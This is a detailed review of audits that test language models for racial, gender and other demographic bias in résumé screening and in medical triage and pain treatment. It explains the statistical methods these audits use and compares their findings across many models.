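McNemar's test doesn't require a measured noise floor. One answer to each version is enough, provided that the cases are independent of one another.

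The paired gap can still miss a real effect when different cases push in opposite directions. If a model favours men by ten points for construction jobs and women by ten points for nursing jobs, then in an audit with 500 pairs of each, about as many decisions would change in favour of men as in favour of women. The paired gap would be close to zero, even though the applicant's sex influenced decisions for both kinds of job.

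Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem with 300 cases. When a ten-point effect ran the same way in every case, McNemar's test detected it in 94 percent of the simulated audits. When the effect favoured one version in half the cases and the other version in the rest, the test detected it in 5 percent, which is no higher than the test's allowed false-alarm rate. The flip rates were nearly the same, at 12.2 and 11.7 percent. With sixteen cases, the test detected even the consistent effect in less than 1 percent of the simulated audits.

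An auditor who suspects such a pattern in advance can test construction and nursing separately. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate the effect in each case by running both versions many times. An 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 60 percent in a single case requires nearly 400 runs of each version.

### Names, cases and the number of comparisons

More runs do not make up for too few names. If Lakisha is the only Black name in an audit, 10,000 runs still test only that name. With several names per group, the auditor can leave out each name in turn, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to check whether the gap between groups depends on one of them.

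Suppose a model recommends less pain relief for Black patients in one case about a broken leg. Fifty runs of that case might produce fifty differences, but they all come from the same case. An analyst who counts them as independent observations will be far too confident that the model treats Black patients worse in general. Clustering by case avoids this error by averaging the differences within each case and then comparing the averages across cases.

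Clustering can reduce the apparent amount of evidence drastically. In part of their audit, Young and Matthews had 60 pairs for each comparison but only six cases. If a model had no bias, the differences in all six cases would still point the same way with a probability of 2 in 64, or 3.1 percent. No number of extra runs could give a p-value below that. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.)

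Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups. At the 5 percent level, an unbiased model would produce 1.8 significant results on average, and if the comparisons were independent, it would have an 84 percent chance of producing at least one. An auditor who reported only the most striking comparison could therefore make an unbiased model look biased.

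Two corrections are common:

- Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5 percent. With seven comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next smallest below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place i with 0.05 × i/m, where m is the number of comparisons. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

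Holm's method is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg. Young and Matthews used it for each set of seven comparisons, which meant the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.007. Their first set of six cases could never have produced a p-value that low, so they relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases. They used Benjamini-Hochberg over all 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. Without correction, about 69 of those would have come out significant at the 0.05 level by chance if there were no real effects.

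### When a null result means something

Corrections make false alarms rarer but real effects harder to find, so an audit may report no significant gap only because its sample was too small. One way to check is to calculate the smallest gap that the audit would detect 80 percent of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the example with 1,000 pairs and 80 changed decisions, the standard error is 0.9 points, so the smallest reliably detectable gap is 2.5 points. A null result from that audit would be weak evidence against a gap of 2.1 points, the size that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers.

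Noise raises this threshold. Ul Haq and colleagues found statistically significant score differences between groups in Jev, a decision model whose scores hardly varied between runs. None of these differences was larger than 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated differences for GPT-6 Luna were of similar size, but its scores varied about eight times as much, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers warn against reading Luna's result as an absence of bias.

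To argue that a gap is negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so it fits within a margin of five points but not within a margin of three. The gap is also significantly different from zero. Both results can hold because the name affects decisions, but by less than five points.

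The conclusion depends on the margin, and there is no agreed way to choose one. For pain ratings, Young and Matthews allowed one point on a ten-point scale, half the change that counts as clinically important for a patient with chronic pain. They acknowledge that this is generous for a difference between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the disparities an earlier audit had reported, so a successful test would rule out a gap of that size. In hiring, a margin of ten percentage points would treat the gap Kline and colleagues found as equivalent to zero, which few people would accept.

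An audit can also find nothing because of a mistake in the analysis, such as mislabelled groups. Auditors can check for this by planting a disparity in the data. For example, they might lower every score for one group by half a point, repeat the analysis and see whether it finds a gap of about half a point. They can then plant smaller disparities to learn how small a gap the analysis can detect. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this, their analysis reliably recovered large disparities but not ones as small as those in dispute.

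Planting a disparity in the results doesn't show whether the model noticed the names, so the auditor still has to ask the model about each applicant's group, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

### Checking that only the group differs

Auditors often rerun part of an experiment with a small change, and the part they pick may not be balanced across groups. Vohra and Ravikiran reran a subset of their job applications with reworded instructions, and applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale than those with white names. This gap was weak evidence that the wording had brought out a bias, because the subset had paired the Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, the applications with Black names had averaged 2.96 and those with white names 3.39. When the researchers compared the two groups on the same applications, the effect of the new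 wording shrank to 0.01 points. They then drew a new subset in which each group received every application equally often, and again found almost no effect.

The instructions can also differ by accident. In the pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the controlled-substance caution changed in three of four cases for a Black woman on Medicaid, and in three of four for a patient with limited English. Given the noise floor from their main study, such a result looked unlikely to be chance. The researchers then found that the model had refused the original prescribing prompt for the reference patient, and that someone had resent it with an explanation that the cases were invented. The other patients' prompts lacked that explanation, so the researchers discarded both results.

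## Hiring experiments: scoring and ranking identical résumés

Early audits found that chat models tended to favour women and people who were not white, whereas American employers tend to favour white applicants.

### Early results from chat models

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had a language model write templates for 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, including job offers, loans, parole and organ transplants. Filling each template with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. They recorded the probability that Claude assigned to "yes", which can reveal a shift too small to change the decision.

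Claude 2.0 was more favourable to women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less favourable to people over 60. The racial gaps shrank when a name replaced the explicit label, and the gap for Black names was no longer statistically significant.

Five of the 70 scenarios were faulty, and *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) drops them. One was about whether to block a caller's future calls and another about whether to suspend an account permanently, so the "yes" that Tamkin and colleagues counted as favourable would have harmed the person. They probably didn't create the overall pattern, because Claude favoured Black over white people in almost all of the 70 scenarios.

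The audit of Texas teaching applications by Gaebler and colleagues covered eight models and found moderate gaps in the same direction. The researchers then checked whether the gaps for one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, depended on the set-up. They reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts and told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The gaps persisted each time. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the team later extended the audit to eleven models and found differences that were often just a few percentage points. It also suggests that developers may have overcorrected in post-training, the stage after a model's initial learning from text that makes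 it helpful and well behaved.

### Ranking by embedding similarity

Some screening software, including the system that Yashwant and colleagues tested, ranks résumés by their similarity to the job description instead of prompting a model for a judgement. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software compares how closely the lists align. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The usual measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in exactly the same direction.

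A chat model can, at least in principle, follow an instruction to ignore an applicant's race, but an embedding model only turns the résumé's text into numbers, so it can't follow one. The applicant's name is part of that text and changes the numbers slightly. Even a slight change can matter, because many résumés may score almost the same and the employer reads only those at the top.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. For each job description, they selected the 10 percent of résumés closest to it and checked whether the racial or gender groups were equally represented.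 With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the race tests. Men's names had one in 51.9 percent of the gender tests, and women's names in 11.1 percent. Black men fared worst. These percentages measure how often gaps were statistically significant, not their size, and with more than three million comparisons even a small gap can be significant.

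The racial result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black ones in a large collection of text, to mirror the sizes of the two populations. When they switched to white names as rare as the Black ones, Black names were ahead in 51.9 percent of the tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The results with the original names may better predict what would happen to real applicants, since white Americans tend to have more common names. But the reversal means the 85.1 percent figure can't be read as the effect of race alone.

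The matching system that Yashwant and colleagues audited did better. They made ten kinds of demographic change to 100 base candidates, and the shifts in score and the share of candidates who kept their place at the top stayed within tolerance every time. Two ranking measures gave borderline warnings, but one warning was for the neutral baseline, so a demographic change can't have caused it.

### Fourteen chat models on the same pairs

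Gao and colleagues gave fourteen chat models the same 24,024 counterfactual pairs, four for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings. Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, significantly favoured white names. The later models either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap.

In the table, gaps are in percentage points, and "ns" marks a gap whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. Flips are pairs in which only the white name or only the Black name got a "yes".

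| Model | Release | "Yes" rate | Race gap favours | Flips, white / Black | Gender gap favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | white, 2.12 | 953 / 443 | men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | Black, 0.35 (ns) | 1,099 / 1,183 | women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | Black, 0.61 | 381 / 527 | women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | Black, 3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | women, 0.84 |
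| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | 404 / 571 | women, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | Black, 0.16 (ns) | 428 / 467 | women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | Black, 0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | women, 0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | Black, 0.16 (ns) | 1,382 / 1,421 | women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | women, 2.12 |
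| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | Black, 0.40 | 786 / 881 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | Black, 1.04 | 543 / 792 | women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | Black, 0.14 (ns) | 871 / 904 | men, 0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | Black, 0.67 | 193 / 354 | women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | 511 / 895 | women, 0.67 |

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, but the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for the fourteen models tested. Ten of the twelve later models with results on gender favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in the study, 5.80 points in favour of women, but no significant racial gap.

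A model could change many answers when the names were swapped and still show only a small gap between groups. GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 2,803 pairs (11.7 percent), twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes split almost evenly between the two directions. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero but report no reruns of unchanged profiles, so some of these changes may be noise.

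They also report that models favouring white names tend to favour men, and suggest that a common mechanism in post-training shifts both preferences. The correlation computed from the published gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but it falls to roughly zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

### The same models before and after post-training

Gao and colleagues suspected that post-training explained the change of direction, but they didn't test any model without it. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared 20 post-trained models with nine pre-trained ones, which had only learned to continue text.

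The researchers used public labour-market data to invent candidates for 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of American employment. They gave every candidate a known amount of education, work experience and skill, turned these into a résumé and made eight versions of it. A block of text near the top stated the person's gender, whether they were Black or white, and whether they reported a disability. Each model then had to choose one candidate from a pair 70,800 times.

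The two candidates in each choice differed in qualifications as well as identity, so they were not counterfactual pairs. A regression could separate the two effects because the labels did not depend on the qualifications. It also let the researchers express the effect of a label in terms of education.

The post-trained models picked women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, about the same effect as an extra year of education. They picked Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, equivalent to about eight months of education, and disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others, though some models favoured disabled candidates. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. When a candidate had more than one label, the effects roughly added up.

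#### What post-training changed

Across ten comparisons of a post-trained model with its own pre-trained version, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396 percent and for Black candidates by 413 percent. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent.

These percentages are large partly because the starting point was close to zero. The pre-trained models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications either. Post-training increased the weight they gave to every qualification, by 235 to 352 percent. Dividing the effect of each label by the effect of a year of education gives a different picture:

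| Candidate | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | advantage worth 1.2 years | advantage worth 1.3 years |
| Black | advantage worth 0.9 years | advantage worth 1.0 years |
| Disabled | penalty worth 1.6 years | penalty worth 0.9 years |

These figures are rough, especially for the pre-trained models. The advantages grow somewhat more when measured against grades or work experience instead, but the penalty for disability shrinks on all three measures. Post-training made the labels matter more to who got picked, mostly because it made everything on the résumé matter more.

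#### Qualifications and missing information

Wang and colleagues also looked at whether the labels changed how the models weighed qualifications. In the post-trained models, the same increase in general skills helped a woman, a Black candidate or a disabled candidate 60 to 70 percent more than it helped a white man without a disability. Each extra year of work experience also helped women and Black candidates more, but helped disabled candidates slightly less. Human employers sometimes show a similar pattern, perhaps because they assume that someone from a disadvantaged group needed more ability to earn the same credentials.

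Some candidates had no work experience, and their résumés didn't mention general skills, which appeared only in the job descriptions. These gaps hurt women and disabled candidates more than others. The advantage for women fell from about 15 to 10 percent, and the penalty for disabled candidates rose from about 7 to 11 percent. The extra penalty for Black candidates was not statistically significant across the 20 models, but the matched comparisons did show that post-training added such a penalty.

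Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer uses beliefs about a person's group in place of missing information about that person. The models' choices fit that description. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the beliefs implied by those choices are accurate.

#### Training data

To find out why disability fared worse, the researchers examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose training data is fully public. They used language models to classify 110,295 examples from the safety part of the data, and people checked a sample of the labels. Disability appeared in 4.6 percent of the examples, gender in 5.8 percent and race in 5.1 percent. The difference was larger among examples arguing for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

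This is suggestive, but it compares only three groups in one model family's data. Nobody retrained the model with more material about disability to see whether the penalty shrank. Disability also differs from race and gender in ways that could affect the result. Wang and colleagues note that American employers must make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers as well as treat them equally, which can make hiring them look more expensive.

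### Whether the audits could have found a gap

Several other audits from 2026 found little or no racial bias, and some also tested whether their method could have detected it. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, first confirmed that three models responded to real differences in candidate quality. It then tried to provoke bias by using weaker candidates, looser instructions and mentions of "culture fit", but the race and gender gaps stayed very small. The models seemed to prefer candidates who looked more experienced, but most of that apparent preference came from how the résumés were built. The one model with public weights also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

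*Beyond the Name* (2026) shows that the form of the answer can easily hide a difference between groups. Most of the models it audited advanced every candidate, so their yes-or-no decisions couldn't differ by group. When the models gave scores, any effect of ethnicity common to them was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The share of top scores varied more between groups, but the estimates were very imprecise and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

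An auditor also needs to know whether the model can judge résumés at all. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman et al., 2026) found that many models did not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. Given two equally qualified candidates, they did not reliably decline to choose, and they selected demographic groups at different rates.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran a similar check alongside their audit of shortlists. Given a suitable and an unsuitable CV, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the suitable one higher about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even at its best cut-off, it rejected 54 percent of suitable candidates. Gender, ethnicity and origin had no significant effect on its scores, in pools of 41 to 65 candidates. Jev, the decision model whose scores hardly varied between runs, gave CVs with Black names 0.24 points more than those with white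 names, and women's names 0.16 points more than men's. Those differences are tiny, but they are in the same direction as the gaps in most of the models Gao and colleagues tested.

### Effect sizes on one scale

These studies report results in different units, so the gaps are hard to compare. One common scale is a version of the impact ratio that always divides the Black selection rate by the white one.

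| Who decided | Black rate | White rate | Gap in points favours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan | 6.45% | 9.65% | white, 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Employers, Kline and colleagues | 23.0% | 25.1% | white, 2.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues | 89.9% | 92.1% | white, 2.1 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1, Gao and colleagues | 65.8% | 64.2% | Black, 1.6 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues | 43.5% | 40.5% | Black, 3.0 | 1.07 |
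| 20 post-trained models, Wang and colleagues | 52% | 48% | Black, 4 | 1.08 |

The separate rates for the models in Gao and colleagues' audit are approximate because they come from a rounded overall rate and the gap. The last row gives the choices the regression implies between two candidates who differ only in race.

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduces the gap found in field experiments. This is true in percentage points, but as a ratio the model's gap is much smaller than the employers', because the model accepted almost every applicant. The gap looks larger when rejections are compared, since GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10.1 percent of applicants with Black names and 7.9 percent of those with white names, a rate roughly a quarter higher. The comparison of rejections would probably matter more to a company that interviews nine applicants in ten, and the comparison of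 acceptances to one that interviews one in ten.

Wang and colleagues compare their models with 169 field experiments from several countries. In these experiments, employers responded 32 percent less often to Black applicants than to white applicants, 41 percent less often to disabled applicants than to others, and 4 percent more often to women than to men. The models penalized disability much less than the employers did and favored women more.

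The comparison is not exact, because the field experiments measured callbacks and the models had to choose between two people. An employer who likes both candidates can call both, but a forced choice turns even a slight preference into a rejection. The ratio of 1.08 might therefore be closer to 1 if the same models judged one person at a time.

Small gaps in scores cannot be placed on this scale without a cut-off. A difference of 0.13 points affects only candidates who are almost exactly at the cut-off.

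### Did post-training reverse the direction?

Gao and colleagues propose that early models reproduced a preference for white names from their training text, that post-training then pushed later models towards minority names, and that better methods have since brought models closer to neutral. Their main evidence is the contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and the thirteen models that followed. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the audit, so the contrast could reflect a peculiarity of that model rather than a change between generations.

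Other audits did test models from 2023, and their results don't fit a turning point in 2024. Claude 2.0 already favoured women and people who were not white. So did most of the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested, several of which also dated from 2023. These models had been through post-training too, so the results are still compatible with the idea that post-training causes this preference.

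The results for GPT-3.5 conflict. Gaebler and colleagues found that it scored women and minority applicants higher. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and OpenAI may have changed its behaviour in between. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from January 2024. Gao and colleagues list theirs only as GPT-3.5-turbo with a release date of May 2023, and OpenAI gave that name to several versions in succession. The tasks also differed. Gaebler and colleagues asked for scores on long teaching applications, most with interview transcripts, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on short profiles for many kinds of entry-level job. Nobody has run both versions on both tasks.

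The matched comparisons by Wang and colleagues are better evidence about post-training, because each pair of models shares the same architecture and initial training. They show that post-training strengthens a slight preference for women and Black candidates that the pre-trained models already had. That slight preference is only weak evidence about what the models had learned from their initial text, because the pre-trained models hardly responded to the résumés. Wang and colleagues also used explicit labels, so their pre-trained models might still favour white candidates when a name is the only cue.

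The embedding models are weak evidence for a reversal. All three descend from Mistral 7B, were trained further to match texts, and mostly favoured white names. Gaebler and colleagues tested a chat version of Mistral 7B and found small racial gaps that generally favoured minority applicants. But the embedding result flipped when the names were equally common, so the difference between the embedding models and the chat model may have little to do with post-training.

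The claim that newer models are approaching neutrality is based mainly on OpenAI's models, where the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to almost nothing. The panel as a whole shows no such trend. GLM-5.1, the newest model, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points and its Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost none, but the later model is also about nine times as large.

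A direct test would give Gao and colleagues' pairs to the pre-trained and post-trained versions of the same models, using equally common names for both groups. If the pre-trained versions favoured white names and the post-trained ones did not, that would be a reversal. Researchers would first need to check that the pre-trained versions can tell a strong résumé from a weak one. Otherwise, the results would be little help in judging either explanation.

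## Medical experiments: triage and treatment of identical patients

Medical audits are harder to design than hiring audits, because a patient's age or sex can legitimately change the right answer.

Most medical audits use clinical vignettes, short written cases that give a patient's age, symptoms, examination findings and vital signs. In one case from Young and Matthews, a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left side has vomited twice and is pacing the room, and a test has found blood in the urine. The model plays an emergency physician, rates the pain from 0 to 10 and chooses a class of painkiller. The patient is a Black woman in one version and a white man in another.

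The results are also harder to interpret than those of hiring experiments, where a "yes" is good for the applicant. A CT scan can find a hidden illness but exposes the patient to radiation, and a strong opioid relieves pain but can lead to dependence. A difference in the care recommended for two patients therefore doesn't show which of them the model treated worse.

### When a patient's group should change the answer

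Suppose a patient has a new headache and a jaw that hurts when chewing. At 72, these symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. The disease almost never occurs before age 50, so a model is right to order an urgent blood test for a 72-year-old but not for a 28-year-old with the same symptoms. In another of Young and Matthews' cases, a 45-year-old has broken a thigh bone falling off a ladder. Race has no bearing on whether a broken thigh needs a strong painkiller, so there would be no medical reason for a model to offer one only when the patient is white.

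Researchers don't always make this distinction. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and counted any systematic variation by gender, race or age as bias. By that definition, 22 of the studies found bias. For example, GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often for older people, which a good doctor might do too. Omar and colleagues also warn that studies finding no bias are less likely to be published.

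An auditor can avoid the problem by deciding which differences are acceptable before running the model. Clinicians who have seen none of the answers go through the cases and record whether each change to the patient should affect each decision, and in which direction. The auditor then deposits the list in a dated public registry, so that nobody can later excuse an embarrassing gap as good medicine. A few entries might look like this:

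| Case | Change to the patient | Decision | Registered expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New headache, jaw pain when chewing | Age 28 to age 72 | Urgent blood test | More often for the older patient |
| Broken thigh bone | White to Black | Strong opioid | No difference |
| Pneumonia, stable | Housed to homeless | Hospital admission | More often for the homeless patient is acceptable |
| Severe chest pain | Housed to homeless | Urgency | No difference |

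The last two rows show why the list has to cover each decision separately. A patient with nowhere to rest or store medicine may be safer in hospital, but homelessness doesn't make a possible heart attack any less urgent.

The clinicians also have to consider the other information in the case. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so a doctor may reasonably take race into account in deciding whether to suspect it. Once the notes state that the patient has the disease, as they do in one of Young and Matthews' cases, race adds nothing to the diagnosis. Young and Matthews repeated their first study's analysis without this case and reached the same conclusions.

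Young and Matthews did not preregister either of their studies, but they avoided most of the difficulty by testing only race and sex, and only decisions about pain. Audits that test more labels and decisions are more likely to run into it.

### Emergency patients with social labels

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published one of the largest clinical audits in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that it covered nine models, 1,000 emergency cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million outputs. The labels affected how urgently the models recommended that patients be seen. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), income affected which patients the models recommended for advanced imaging, and the models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients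 six to seven times more often than clinically indicated.

That last figure compares the models with a clinical standard. A model that referred far too many patients from every group would also exceed the standard, so the figure doesn't measure a gap between groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) instead describes it as a comparison with other groups.

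An earlier preprint with half as many cases, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives results for individual labels, though its figures differ from those of the published study. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the 500 emergency cases. Two physicians reviewed 200 of them and revised fewer than 5 percent. Nine other models then judged each case without a label and with each of 23 labels. They decided whether the patient was urgent, how much testing to do, where to treat the patient and whether to recommend a mental-health assessment.

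The table shows the labels that had a statistically significant effect when the researchers combined all nine models.

| Decision | More likely with the label | Less likely with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent triage | Black, Native American, homeless, transgender | |
| Advanced testing | High income | Low income |
| Hospital admission | Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, homeless, transgender | Middle income, student |
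| Mental-health assessment | Gay or lesbian, bisexual, transgender, homeless | |

The effects on triage were small. The labels in the first row raised the share of patients marked urgent by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. The labels in the last row raised recommendations for a mental-health assessment by 2.5 to 32 points.

Omar and colleagues also gave each model a bias score, the average absolute difference between a labelled group and the unlabelled patients. For the mental health decision, scores ranged from 2.2 percent for a small Gemma 2 model to 25 percent for Qwen-2-72B. No model scored above 2.4 percent for the other three decisions.

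The triage scores, which ran from 0.7 to 2.3 percent, could be mostly noise. The researchers didn't repeat any prompts, and the bias score is an absolute difference, so a net random difference in either direction makes it positive. With the 8.7 percent noise floor of Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, 500 cases would produce a bias score of about 1 percent even without bias. Noise of that size can't explain most of the mental-health scores.

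The preprint also made 828 comparisons with unlabelled patients, one for each combination of nine models, 23 labels and four decisions. It tested each at the 5 percent level, so about 41 would appear significant by chance if the labels had no effect. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that the main differences in the published study held after correction for multiple testing.

### Unusual labels and clinical information

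A label might change the answer simply because it is unusual in an emergency note, regardless of which group it names. One of the preprint's examples is a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the models did not recommend a mental-health assessment until the researchers added certain labels, including "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender", but also "heterosexual". "Heterosexual" had this effect in four of the preprint's five examples. Two physicians found no clinical reason for an assessment in any of these cases.

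A doctor who records a back-pain patient's sexual orientation presumably thinks it is relevant, and a model may respond to that implication. A test can separate this effect from a stereotype about gay people only if the comparison patient is labelled heterosexual rather than left unlabelled. Omar and colleagues report a gap even in this comparison, with the models recommending assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about 32 percent more often than for heterosexual patients.

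The oddness of the labels can't explain every result either. "High-income" and "low-income" are both odd in an emergency note, but one increased testing and the other reduced it. One small model, Phi-3.5-mini, recommended fewer mental-health assessments for Arab and Asian patients than for unlabelled ones.

The labels may also be clinically relevant. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, but doubt that this justifies such large increases. A higher rate of depression might justify a screening question, but it is a much weaker reason to recommend an assessment for someone who came in with a strained back. The recommendation could also lead staff to treat a physical complaint as psychological.

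The researchers questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which a label had led it to recommend an assessment. In 30 of them it cited the patient's group, often saying that such patients were more vulnerable and that doctors tended to miss their problems. When challenged, it withdrew the recommendation in 20 of those 30 cases and in four of the other ten. Omar and colleagues take the reversals as evidence that bias had influenced the original answers. But chat models often change their answers when a user challenges them, even if they were right, so the reversals are weak evidence of what caused the original recommendations.

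Some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in gastroenterology. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases of digestive complaints with 33 sets of labels. The models recommended a mental-health assessment more often for homeless patients of every race than for unlabelled patients, with an odds ratio of 1.63 for Black homeless patients. If the models recommended an assessment for 20 percent of unlabelled patients, that ratio would mean about 29 percent for Black homeless patients. The odds ratios for low-income and unemployed patients were just under 1.5. These results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the study again compared labelled patients with unlabelled ones.

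Other designs are better at separating the explanations. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) words each of 32 patient characteristics both positively and negatively, so both versions contain an extra phrase. It reports discriminatory behaviour through these proxies. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of 100 dizziness cases that varied both the patient's description and the amount of clinical detail, so it can test whether models rely more on a label when they are given less information about the patient.

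### Pain ratings and opioid decisions

Young and Matthews looked for a bias well documented in human doctors. In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities get less treatment for pain than white patients. Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found that half of a sample of white medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and white people, and that those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. The evidence on sex is less consistent, but in one emergency department, 45 percent of women with acute abdominal pain received an opioid, compared with 56 percent of men with similar pain scores.

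In a pilot, the cases included each patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models returned that rating every time. An audit using those cases would have found no bias in these two models, because they weren't assessing the pain themselves. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as moaning when moved or lying still in a dark room.

Their first study tested four open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. Each model judged six cases for patients of four races and both sexes, and the researchers compared every other group with white men. No difference was statistically significant after correction, and the largest gap in pain ratings was 0.12 points on the ten-point scale. Gemma 3 appeared to rate the pain of patients with white male names slightly lower than everyone else's. Most of that gap came from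 one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If the study had used only that name for white men, it would have suggested a bias against them.

Six cases were too few to conclude much about opioids. The first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between men and women in the emergency department.

The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. It also tested 17 of these configurations on the 50 clinician-written cases from the Q-Pain dataset. Of 1,386 comparisons with white men, 25 had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, and none did after correction across the whole study.

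The pain ratings rule out all but tiny gaps. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The opioid decisions were less precise:

- For whether to offer an opioid, 170 of the 238 differences were equivalent to zero within five percentage points. A margin wide enough to cover all of them would be 16.3 points.
- For whether to recommend the high dose, 118 were equivalent within five points, and the margin for all of them would be 15.7 points.

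Even the precise result depends on the cases. The expert who wrote the Q-Pain cases recommended a low dose of an opioid in all 50, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to at least 95 percent of white men. A patient's identity is unlikely to change such an easy decision. The cases also can't show whether a model gives some groups opioids they shouldn't have.

Changing the patient's identity altered answers slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt, with a median excess of half a percentage point. This excess could be chance, but it could also reflect larger shifts in individual cases, some favouring one group and some the other. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift in the probability of an answer adds only its square to the rate at which answers change, so shifts of about seven percentage points could produce an excess this small (0.07² ≈ 0.005).

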